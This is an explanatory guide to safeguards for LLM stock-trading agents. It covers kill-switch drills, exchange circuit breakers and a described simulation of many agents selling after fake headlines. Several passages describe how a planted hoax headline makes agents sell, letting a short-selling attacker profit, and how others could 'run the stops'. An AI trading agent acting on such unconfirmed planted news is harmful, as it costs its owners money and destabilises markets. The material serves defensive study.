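The owner can test the kill switch on a quiet day. The test should run first in a paper account and then in the real one, with a resting order to buy one share at $80, far enough below the market that it won't fill. The owner presses the switch two minutes into a round, so that the model's decision arrives after the halt.

| What to record | Good result |
|---|---|
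| Time from the switch to the last order that reaches the broker | Under a second |
| The model's order two minutes later | A rejection in the gateway's log |
| Time until the broker confirms the last cancellation | A few seconds |
| Orders left | The stop-loss at $97 and nothing else |
| Positions left | 300 shares, in the broker's app as well as in the supervisor's log |
| Time from the first alert to the press of the switch | Short enough that the owner can afford the loss in between |

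The most important number is the time between triggering the kill switch and the agent's last order, because an agent with a working switch should send no orders after it is triggered, however long its rounds are. The owner should take this time from the broker's records. If it is 120 seconds, the switch only stops the agent from starting its next round, and the current round still ends in a trade.

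The owner's response to an alert is likely to be the longest delay. An owner at a desk may need 20 seconds, while one in a meeting may need an hour. RTS 6 requires firms to test regularly whether the responsible staff can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. If the owner is often out of reach, the kill switch needs an automatic trigger.

Later drills can remove the agent's computer, the owner's phone and the gateway, one at a time. One drill should be run while the market is closed, since some cancellations don't work then. Another should flood the gateway with a thousand test orders in the paper account, because Knight's monitoring screen lagged when trading was heaviest. RTS 6 has a similar test for firms, which uses twice the highest number of messages from the past six months.

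A drill can itself cause an accident. In October 2011, ten months before its router failed, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data on Monday morning and generated price quotes from it, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its drill checklist, but the SEC criticised it for fixing only this fault without considering whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. At the end of a drill, before releasing the block, the owner should compare the agent's prices with the broker's app, delete the test orders, and confirm that the stop-loss is still in place.

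## What exchange circuit breakers do and what they miss

An exchange's circuit breaker stops everyone, including an owner who wants to sell, from trading a stock, a futures contract or the whole US stock market, whereas a kill switch stops only one agent. The circuit breaker protects the 300 shares from some sudden falls but not from slow ones, and the owner's stops and timers have to allow for trading halts.

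### The main types of pause

CME Group, the futures exchange operator, has several mechanisms of its own. In the table, a "tick" is the smallest amount a price can move.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Reference price | Length | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down, for one US stock | 15 seconds at a price band, 5% away for large stocks | Average of the last five minutes | Five minutes or more | Auction at the listing exchange |
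| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | Previous day's close | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | Reopening of each stock |
| CME stop logic | Triggered stop orders that would push the price too far | Recent price | Seconds | One opening price for all |
| CME Velocity Logic | A set number of ticks within a set time | Prices within that time | Varies, with extensions | One opening price, after a range check |
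| CME dynamic circuit breaker, for crypto futures | A 10% move within 60 minutes | High and low of the last 60 minutes | Two minutes | A new 60-minute window |

The reference price, from which a breaker measures a fall, largely determines which crashes trigger it. Yesterday's close stays the same all day, so a slow fall eventually reaches the threshold. A five-minute average falls along with the price, so a slow fall may never trigger the breaker.

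### Limit Up-Limit Down step by step

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges first tried out simple pauses for single stocks. In April 2011 they proposed Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) to replace them, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's text. For a large company's stock that has been trading at $100, it works like this:

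1. A central data processor averages the stock's trade prices over the last five minutes and sets price bands 5% away, at $95 and $105. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands.
2. The processor moves the bands only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and it keeps each reference price for at least 30 seconds.
3. If the lowest offer falls to $95 and nobody is bidding that much, the stock enters a "limit state". The bands stop moving, and traders have 15 seconds to buy or withdraw all the shares on offer at $95.
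4. If any are left, the listing exchange declares a pause. Traders can still see bids and offers, but no trades take place.
5. After five minutes the exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction. The pause lasts until it has a reopening price.

An auction collects orders and executes them all at one price, usually the one at which the most shares can trade. Suppose sellers offer 5,000 shares at any price and 3,000 more at $92 or higher. Buyers want 2,000 shares at up to $94, another 4,000 at up to $92 and another 6,000 at up to $90. The number of shares that can trade is 2,000 at $94, 6,000 at $92 and 5,000 at $90. The stock therefore reopens at $92, and everyone who offered to sell at any price gets $92.

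The 5% band applies to stocks above $3 in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and to heavily traded funds. The band is 10% for other stocks above $3 and 20% for stocks between $0.75 and $3. For large stocks, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, so a large stock could drop 8% at once at 3:50 p.m. without reaching its band. A stock still paused in the last ten minutes doesn't trade again until the closing auction.

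The bands also limit how low the price of a single sale can go. If buyers disappear while the lower band is at $95, a market order for the 300 shares can't execute at $60. It waits for a buyer at $95 or for the auction.

### A fast fall and a slow one

Suppose the stock falls steadily from $100, with trades spread evenly over time. The table compares a fall of $4 a minute with one of $1 a minute.

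| Speed | Time since the start | Price | Five-minute average | Lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 a minute | 30 seconds | $98.00 | $99.90 | $95.00 |
| $4 a minute | 60 seconds | $96.00 | $99.60 | $95.00 |
| $4 a minute | 75 seconds | $95.00 | $99.38 | $95.00 |
| $1 a minute | 2 minutes | $98.00 | $99.60 | $95.00 |
| $1 a minute | 4 minutes | $96.00 | $98.40 | $94.05 |
| $1 a minute | 6 minutes | $94.00 | $96.50 | $92.18 |
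| $1 a minute | 8 minutes | $92.00 | $94.50 | $90.34 |
| $1 a minute | 10 minutes | $90.00 | $92.50 | $88.55 |

In the fast fall, the price reaches the band at 75 seconds, before the average has moved by 1%. If sellers keep the offer there, the pause begins at 90 seconds.

In the slow fall, the owner loses $3,000 in ten minutes without a pause. After five minutes of steady decline, the price is below its five-minute average by the amount it falls in two and a half minutes. At $1 a minute, that is $2.50, about half the distance to the band. Trading also tends to get heavier as the price drops in a crash, which adds more low prices to the average and makes a pause even less likely. For the same reason, LULD did not pause trading in Wang and Saxena's simulated headline crashes, where the agents' sales arrived over four minutes.

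In the earlier examples' 9% fall over five minutes, the price would touch the band after about 200 seconds, and trading would pause 15 seconds later at about $94. A stop at $97 would have sold before the pause, and a fast path with a 1% threshold would have frozen the agent three minutes before it.

### How often stocks pause

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses across both price directions, so about 89% of limit states ended without a pause.

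Few of the pauses involve large companies. Based on the committee's daily averages, roughly 1,000 large stocks had about 100 pauses in the year, or one per stock every ten years. Smaller companies' stocks above $3 accounted for about 65% of all pauses, averaging more than one and a half per stock that year. An owner whose agent trades small companies should therefore treat a pause as a normal event. The first 15 minutes of the day make up 4% of the trading time but had 17% of the pauses.

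A stock can also become impossible to sell even when trading isn't paused. In a "straddle state", for example, the best bid is below the lower band while the lowest offer is still within the bands. The bid is visible but can't execute, so a market order to sell can't be filled. The committee counted more than a million straddle states in 2025, though it considers them much less significant than pauses. In the last quarter, smaller companies' stocks spent an average of 2.3% of the first 15 minutes of trading in this state, or about 20 seconds a day.

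### The hours without a pause

LULD sets its first reference price from the opening price. If a stock closes at $99 and opens at $88 the next day, the new bands are $83.60 and $92.40, and the 11% drop doesn't trigger anything. The regular bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m.

No substantive change to the plan took effect in 2025, but exchanges are preparing to trade stocks for 23 hours a day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for the hours from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. These bands stay fixed overnight. The lower band is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher of the two. If the example's stock closes at $99 and trades at $97 at 7:45, the lower band is $77.60.

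Hitting an overnight band doesn't start an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt the stock at its discretion, and trading then stays closed until the overnight session ends. The 300 shares could lose $6,720 overnight, measured from the $100 purchase price, without touching the band. The bands end at 4:00 a.m. so that prices can react freely to early company news. An agent that can run around the clock can trade during these hours, so the gateway should reject its orders outside the regular session unless its strategy needs them.

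### Market-wide halts and March 2020

All US stock exchanges stop trading in every stock for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again if it falls 13% (NYSE Rule 7.12 is one version of the shared rules). Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000.

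Market-wide halts catch slow falls that LULD misses. An index that loses 0.25% a minute reaches the first level after 28 minutes. But these halts don't react to a crash in a single stock. If a stock that makes up 1% of the index loses half its value, the index falls by only 0.5%.

The 7% halt triggered on four days in March 2020, during the first wave of the coronavirus pandemic.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
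|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. A working group of exchanges and market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can check how those days would have gone without halts. For the owner of the 300 shares, a halt delays a loss and may not reduce it. A $30,000 holding that fell with the index on 16 March lost $3,600.

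### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The best evidence that a short pause can help comes from futures. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes how a large trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed for 9% of recent trading volume and ignored price and time, so it sold faster as volume rose, and buyers withdrew.

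At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop logic checks whether executing triggered stop orders would trigger more of them and push the price beyond a set range. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

Individual stocks had no such pause, and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 stocks and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their values minutes earlier, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The E-mini may have recovered partly because sellers had run out of urgent orders, but the contrast with stocks made a strong case for LULD.

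Five seconds is enough only for traders whose computers react immediately. Forty-eight such pauses would fit into one round of the example's agent.

CME has since added a trigger that works whatever causes the price to move. According to CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, it pauses a contract when the price moves by a set number of ticks within a set time. In stock index, metal, energy, Treasury and currency futures, a trigger in the lead month (the main contract) pauses the whole group of related futures. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When the pause is due to end, the exchange checks whether the likely opening price is within a wider range. If it isn't, the exchange waits and checks again, up to a maximum number of times.

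If a market order would trigger Velocity Logic, the exchange cancels the order and keeps the market open. An agent that trades futures may therefore receive an acknowledgment followed by a cancellation, with its position unchanged. The code around the agent has to process the cancellation, or it will record a sale that never happened.

CME also halts its crypto futures for two minutes after a 10% move within 60 minutes, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. CME Group's *What are Dynamic Circuit Breakers?* explains that the limits depend on the highest and lowest prices in that window. A steady fall of 0.2% a minute, far too slow to trigger a breaker based on a five-minute average, triggers this one after 50 minutes. The window restarts after each halt, so the next 10% move is measured from the reopening.

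### When the pauses themselves caused trouble

The market fall on 24 August 2015 was a severe test of LULD. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the 9:30 open, the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% and E-mini futures had hit their 5% limit. *US Equity Market Structure* (Madhavan and Rosenblum, 2015) describes a flood of market and stop-loss sell orders at the open. Madhavan and Rosenblum wrote for BlackRock, which sells exchange-traded funds and had a reason to blame the market's structure.

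The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts on August 24, 2015, about 30 times the daily average for 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, an average of more than three each, while 80% of such products had none. One financial adviser had set stops 15% below the market, but they sold at a loss of about 30%. On a $30,000 position, that is a loss of about $9,000 instead of the planned $4,500.

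Price bands can also slow a recovery. Suppose a fund worth $95 a share opens at $70 because few buyers are ready. The upper band is $73.50, so buyers who know the fund's value soon push the price to that limit and trading pauses. If each reopening could raise the price by only 5%, the fund would need six pauses, or half an hour, to get back to about $94. Anyone whose stop-loss sold at $70 would have received $25 a share less than the fund was worth.

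Real reopenings were less rigid, but NYSE Arca, which lists many funds, limited the prices at which those funds could reopen. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that these auctions produced prices that were less scattered than at other exchanges but left many orders unexecuted. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the fixes, including wider price limits for reopening auctions and automatic extensions of a halt when buy and sell orders are far out of balance. With these extensions, a five-minute pause can last ten minutes or more.

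### Does an approaching halt speed up the selling?

Critics argue that traders who expect a halt sell early, while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models how a market behaves as it nears a circuit breaker's threshold. The market has two groups of investors who disagree about a stock's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. This is safe while they can sell at any time, but they can't sell during a halt, and the price may be much lower afterwards. They therefore sell stock to pay off their loans before the halt, and the pessimists will buy it only at a lower price. The price falls and becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold, and both changes make the halt more likely.

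Selling before a trading halt can be sensible for an investor with a margin account. Suppose an investor holds 300 shares bought at $100, using $15,000 of borrowed money. If trading stops at $93 and reopens at $75, the investor loses $7,500, half of their own money. Selling at $94 would have limited the loss to $1,800.

China's experience seems to fit the theory. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index triggered both halts that day. On 7 January the first halt came about 12 minutes after the open. Within about two minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

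But China's thresholds were unusually tight. If the index's daily volatility was 2.5%, roughly its 2015 level, a random walk would touch −5% on about one day in 22. The second threshold was also only two percentage points below the first, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to act quickly. In the US the gap is six points, and the S&P 500 didn't reach the second threshold, a 13% fall, on any of the four days it triggered the first in March 2020. There were also other reasons for Chinese stocks to fall that week, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The CSI 300 fell about another 10% by the end of January with no breaker in force.

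The model also omits much of what halts are for, because its investors trade only to share risk. It has no faulty algorithms, false headlines or buyers who need a few minutes to find cash. It therefore shows that a halt does some harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit. The magnet effect is probably real where a halt is long and its threshold is close to ordinary daily moves. It should be weaker for LULD, because being unable to trade for five minutes is much less dangerous than being unable to trade overnight. An owner who hasn't borrowed on margin has little reason to join a rush to sell before a halt, since no lender can force a sale at the reopening.

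### The agent's orders and stops during a pause

In the earlier example of a fast fall of $4 a minute, the price passes $97 after 45 seconds, so a stop there sells at about $97, well before the pause. A stop at $94 has not triggered when trading pauses at $95. If trading reopens at $94 or lower, the stop sells near the reopening price, and otherwise it remains in place.

The agent keeps running through the pause. Suppose it read the market 60 seconds into the fall, when the price was $96, and sends its order at 300 seconds, during a pause that began at 90 seconds and lasts until at least 390. The broker may reject the order, hold it or pass it to the auction. The LULD Plan's website refers traders to each exchange's rules for handling such orders, and the owner should also ask the broker. A market sell order that reaches the auction fills at whatever price the auction produces.

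The next round is worse because the agent reads the market again at 300 seconds, when the last price is still $95. The model may mistake this for a stable price. Its order arrives at 540 seconds, two and a half minutes after the earliest possible reopening, when the stock may be trading at $88. The gateway prevents both mistakes if it blocks the agent's orders during the pause and then rejects any order based on prices read before the reopening.

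The fast path needs a similar correction. If it releases the agent after ten calm minutes, it will count a 15-minute market-wide halt as calm and release the agent before trading resumes. The timer should count only minutes when the stock is open for trading. To tell a paused stock from a quiet one, the code has to read the pause notices that exchanges publish with their market data.

A pause is also a good time for the owner to act, because taking time to decide doesn't lose money while nobody can trade. In those five minutes, the owner can check whether the headline is true and cancel the agent's pending buy orders. The owner can also submit an order to sell at the reopening for at least $90, if the broker accepts it. The shares then sell for $92 if that is the auction price, but the owner keeps them if the price is $88.

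Agents that trade options can rely on these protections even less, because LULD's price bands don't cover options. At CME, when Velocity Logic pauses a futures contract, traders in the related options can only cancel orders until the pause ends. An agent that had sold one option but not yet bought another to hedge it would have to wait to buy the hedge.

### What an agent's own halt can copy

Much of an exchange's design also works for one agent.

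| Exchange feature | Version for the agent |
|---|---|
| Moving reference price | A freeze after a 1% fall in 60 seconds |
| Fixed reference price | A freeze after a 7% fall from yesterday's close, which also catches slow falls |
| Levels that get stricter | A timed freeze first, then a halt until the owner releases it |
| Price check before reopening | A release only if the price is within a set range of its level at the freeze |
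| Limit on repeated checks | A call to the owner after three failed checks |
| Reopening auction | None |
| Pause for all traders | None |

The 15-second grace period is less useful for a single agent. It prevents about nine out of ten pauses that would affect the whole market, but a false freeze of one agent does so little harm that the gateway can freeze it immediately.

The auction is the feature of an exchange pause that the owner of a halted agent will miss most. During the pause, buyers have time to send orders, and the auction combines them into one price, which can improve the price at which everybody sells. Halting an agent stops it from making new mistakes but doesn't attract buyers. If the stock falls another 10% during the halt, the agent's shares fall with it, and when the agent resumes, it trades at whatever prices the market offers.

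Unlike an exchange halt, halting a single agent leaves the market open, so the stop-loss can still sell. The owner's thresholds are also private, so other traders can't rush to sell before they are reached. The model could sell early if its prompt said that trading freezes after a 1% fall. Whether an LLM would do this is a guess, but leaving the threshold out of the prompt has no downside.

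## When many agents stop or sell at once

An agent that sells 300 shares of a large company barely moves the price. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares of a thinly traded stock within a few minutes, every sale lowers the price for the rest, so a stop that protects one owner can harm the others. To study this, Wang and Saxena first measured how three LLMs trade after a shock, then simulated a market with up to 800 agents that traded the same way.

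### What three models do after a fake headline

The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received 108 market snapshots three times, for 324 calls per model. A snapshot showed the last five minutes of prices and a position of 300 shares, and the model had to answer with a single order to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered nine price changes between −6% and +6%, three large US stocks, and positions that were either new or worth 3% less than they cost. Half of the snapshots also contained an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

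Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The oldest, a fake press release from 2000, cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

| Input | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced SEC report | Sells in 77% of cases | Sells in 100% | Sells in 100% |
| No news | Never trades | Sells after large falls if under water (89% of cases at −6%) | Buys dips with a new position (up to 67%), sometimes sells if under water (up to 33%) |
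| Emulex press release, 2000 | Sells in 100% | Sells in 100% | Sells in 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | Nearly always holds | Sells in 99% | Sells in 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Nearly always holds | Sells in 99% | Sells in 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | Never sells | Sells in 25% | Sells in 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna was the most careful with the hoaxes and usually wrote that the Associated Press and Pentagon items needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the press release, which looked like an official source.

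Gemini's result for the Associated Press tweet comes from a version that replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It had apparently memorised the event, which would not help it recognise a new hoax.

Changing the prompt or the type of bad news made little difference. Wang and Saxena gave Luna and DeepSeek a prompt in the style of the multi-role designs, with summaries from analysts and a risk manager who urges caution, and also tried other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation. DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination, and Luna in at least 20.

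Two of the three are "flash" models, built for speed, and stronger models might check more before selling. The models also had no way to look for a second source during the test, while a real agent might have a news search.

### How the simulated market sets a price

The simulation runs for one hour in one-second steps. It has a single stock whose true value stays at $100, and each second the price changes by

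price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

Here λ is the price impact of one share. It is $0.0004 in a calm market and rises to as much as five times that after a volatile minute, because buyers tend to withdraw when prices swing. An order to sell 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 12 to 60 cents. The noise is typically about a cent.

Value traders pull the price back toward the true value of $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. If somebody sells 200 shares a second, the price settles at about $97.50, where the value traders buy 200 shares a second.

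Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle. It buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model, adjusted for recent prices and its gain or loss. When an agent sells, it sells its whole position in one order.

One of three shocks begins after ten minutes:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches each agent with a probability of 14/15. Without any agents, it lowers the price by only 0.1%.
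- A sell program with no attacker behind it sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6%.
- An outside crash, modelled on 2010, comes from a program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. The price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes.

Wang and Saxena count a fall in price to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. They ran each setting 50 times, using the same 50 sets of random noise for every setting so that the results are comparable.

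### Crashes that agents cause or deepen

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the fake headline causes a flash crash in 2% of runs. This rises to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The results for the other two models are within eight percentage points of these.

With 400 agents, the price falls about 9.6% in response to a report that has no effect on the company's value. On average, the agents' owners end up 5.2% worse off ($1,560 on a $30,000 position) than if they had kept their shares. An attacker who sold the stock short before posting the headline would profit without hacking any agents.

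The number of shares sold explains only part of this fall. About 373 of the 400 agents receive the headline. If they sold at an even pace over four minutes, they would sell 467 shares a second, and the price would settle less than $6 below the true value. The rest of the fall seems to come from orders that arrive together by chance while the price impact is high. Agents that each sell 300 shares in one order push the price down further than a program that sells the same total smoothly.

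Agents can also turn an ordinary price fall into a crash without any false news. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the sell program ends in a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents start selling once their positions are losing money. Gemini's agents buy some of what is sold as the price falls, so it takes 800 of them to bring the crash rate to 92%. Luna's agents ignore prices and don't add to the risk of a crash.

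In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepen the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fall reaches 24.6% if they decide every 120 seconds and 35.9% if they decide every 60 seconds. Faster agents sell while the original seller is still active, and more of their sales arrive before the value traders can absorb them.

The simulated version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the US pause for single stocks, never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, even though the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The pause helped more in the outside crash, where it started twice per run on average and limited the fall to 12.9%, removing a little over half of the extra fall that the agents had added.

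### What the halts changed

Wang and Saxena tested three controls outside the model. The fast path freezes new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. Source corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

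| Controls | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast path provides most of the protection. The first few sales after the headline trip it, and it blocks the orders that are still on their way. The hard limits react later because an agent that sells on the headline hasn't lost anything yet, so 6% of headline runs with 400 agents still crash.

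Corroboration entirely prevents the crash caused by the headline but doesn't address falling prices. It is also easy to defeat. If a second outlet copies the false story and half of the 400 agents accept it as confirmation, 88% of runs crash. No runs crash when the fast path and hard limits are also in place.

The halts can't make the outside crash any shallower than 9.2%, because they act only on the agents and the original seller keeps going.

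### Halting the agent or selling its shares

Once an agent has lost 3%, the hard limit stops it from trading but leaves the 300 shares in its account. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sells the shares at the same 3% loss. The stop-loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses in which the price fell by more than half.

The first stop-losses to trigger push the price down far enough to trigger others, whose sales trigger still more. The fast path doesn't prevent this because stop-loss orders bypass it, and even with it on, the outside crash ended in a collapse in all 150 runs. Letting a stop-loss through a freeze is sensible for one account, but with 400 accounts it cancels the benefit of the freeze.

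The 450 shocks come from testing three models against three types of shock, with 50 runs of each combination. The 50 that didn't lead to a collapse are probably the runs in which Luna's agents faced the sell program, because the price falls only 2.6% there and wouldn't reach a stop 3% below the purchase price. If so, every shock that reached the stops led to a collapse.

The size of the collapse depends heavily on the simulation's price formula. If all 400 stops triggered in the same second, the sale of 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 in a calm market, and by more in a volatile one. The runs seem to have had no price bands, which would prevent trades that far down in a real large stock. Real owners also buy at different prices and set their stops at different distances, which spreads the sales out. Wang and Saxena's result is good evidence that sales from bunched stops can trigger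 more stops, but a poor estimate of how far a real stock would fall.

### Stop-loss cascades in currency markets

Real markets show a much weaker version of the same effect. Currency traders have long said that stop-losses go off in waves. On 7 March 2002, for example, Deutsche Bank reported that the dollar set off one wave of stops as it fell through 130.50 yen and another at 130, then dropped from 129.80 to 129.40 within seconds.

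In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets*, Osler (2002) looked for this pattern in more than two years of minute-by-minute exchange rates. Stop-loss orders are private, so she used a large bank's order book to find where they cluster. Stop-losses to sell cluster just below round numbers, and stop-losses to buy cluster just above them. Take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall, cluster exactly at round numbers.

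If stop-losses feed a trend, exchange rates should move faster after crossing a round number than after crossing an arbitrary one. They did for all three currency pairs. The dollar moved 0.061% against the German mark in the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, compared with 0.054% after an arbitrary one. The move was larger after round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods.

Faster price movement alone doesn't prove that one wave of stops triggers the next, so Osler compared stop-losses with take-profits, which push against a trend and can't form a cascade. Prices responded more to stop-losses, and the response lasted at least two hours, while the response to take-profits faded within half an hour. Both effects tended to be stronger in the New York afternoon, when fewer people trade.

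These effects are tiny next to the simulated collapse. The extra movement of 0.007 percentage points is worth about $2 on a $30,000 position. But that is an average over all crossings, most of which probably involved no cascade. Osler couldn't observe cascades directly, and she notes that her statistics can't prove that the stops caused the movement. The order book is from 1999 and 2000, after the period of her price data. Her evidence supports the direction of Wang and Saxena's result but is little help in estimating its size.

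Osler also mentions "running the stops", in which traders deliberately push the price to a level where they expect many stop-losses. If thousands of agents used the same 3% default, other traders could work out roughly where the agents' stops were.

### One owner's exit and everyone else's

Whether a stop-loss helps its owner depends on why the price fell and how many others are selling. Suppose the 300 shares cost $100 each and the price falls through a stop at $97. The table compares the final loss if the price recovers to $100 with the loss if the company really is worth 8% less.

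| | Price recovers to $100 | True value is now $92 |
|---|---|---|
| Halted agent keeps the shares | $0 | −$2,400 |
| Stop sells at $97 | −$900 | −$900 |
| Stop sells at $90 after hundreds of others | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |

If the stop fills at $97, it costs the owner $900 after a false alarm and saves $1,500 after a real fall, so it pays for itself if more than three in eight of the falls that trigger it are real. If it fills at $90 because too many other stops filled first, the owner would have done better in both cases by keeping the shares.

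Wang and Saxena also simulated true news that lowers the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held the stock. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. Wang and Saxena conclude that a halt doesn't trap investors in a falling stock.

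That holds for a single drop to a new value. If a company is heading for bankruptcy, the price may fall for weeks, and a halted agent keeps its shares the whole time. The simulation ends after an hour, so it can't show this.

A single stop-loss on 300 shares does the market almost no harm, and giving it up wouldn't prevent a cascade. So a private owner should keep it, especially in a large company's stock. An odd stop price such as $96.83 may be slightly better than a round one, if stocks behave like the currencies in Osler's data.

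A broker or platform that sets the rules for thousands of agents should not make a stop-loss the default, because all agents holding a stock would get the same stop distance, even if a formula adjusted it to the stock's volatility. Wang and Saxena recommend that once many agents trade the same stock, a breached loss limit should halt the agent instead of selling its position. Owners who want a stop-loss could still set their own.

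Selling in smaller pieces helps up to a point. When 200 simulated agents each split their sale into four orders over one cycle, the headline caused no crashes, but with 400 or more agents it caused a crash in every run.

### False halts in calm hours

A price trigger can also freeze agents when nothing is wrong, because their own trades move the price. In an hour without a shock, the fast path froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the Gemini agents could not trade for about 24 minutes of the hour.

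Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five lowers these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 freezes per hour. At five, the fast path and hard limits still keep the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

The position cap also reduces trading in calm markets. It is set at 300 shares, the number each agent starts with, so an agent can't buy until it has sold something. With both controls, Gemini's agents traded 4.1% of their holdings in a calm hour instead of 9.8%. Raising the cap to 600 shares brought their trading back to 9.8% and changed the falls under the hard limits by at most 0.1 percentage points.

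### What the robustness checks settle

Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time to see whether the results depended on it. The table shows some of the runs with DeepSeek's trading habits.

| Setting | Headline runs that crash with 200 agents | With 400 agents | Outside crash without agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
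| Price impact that doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| The three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five kinds of investor, from saver to day trader | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Cycles of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |

These checks make it unlikely that the crashes depend on one particular choice of numbers. In every setting, 400 agents deepen the outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the fast path and hard limits keep each fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents.

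Wang and Saxena also replaced the table of probabilities with live calls to Luna, which received the prices that the simulated agents had already moved. The headline crashed the market in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, much as before.

The last row of the table matters most for real agents, which have different designs and don't share a cycle length. When their cycles differ, their sales spread out and 400 agents rarely cause a crash. But 600 agents still cause a crash in 97% of runs, so mixed cycles only raise the number of agents needed to cause one.

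No one yet knows how many agents it would take in a real stock. In the simulation, 400 agents hold $12 million of one thinly traded stock. The average agentic account at Robinhood holds at most $1,700, so at least 7,000 accounts would have to be in the same stock to hold as much. Wang and Saxena estimate that a market five times as deep would need 1,500 agents, about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But with 300 shares each, those agents would hold $45 million, or 18% of the $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts.

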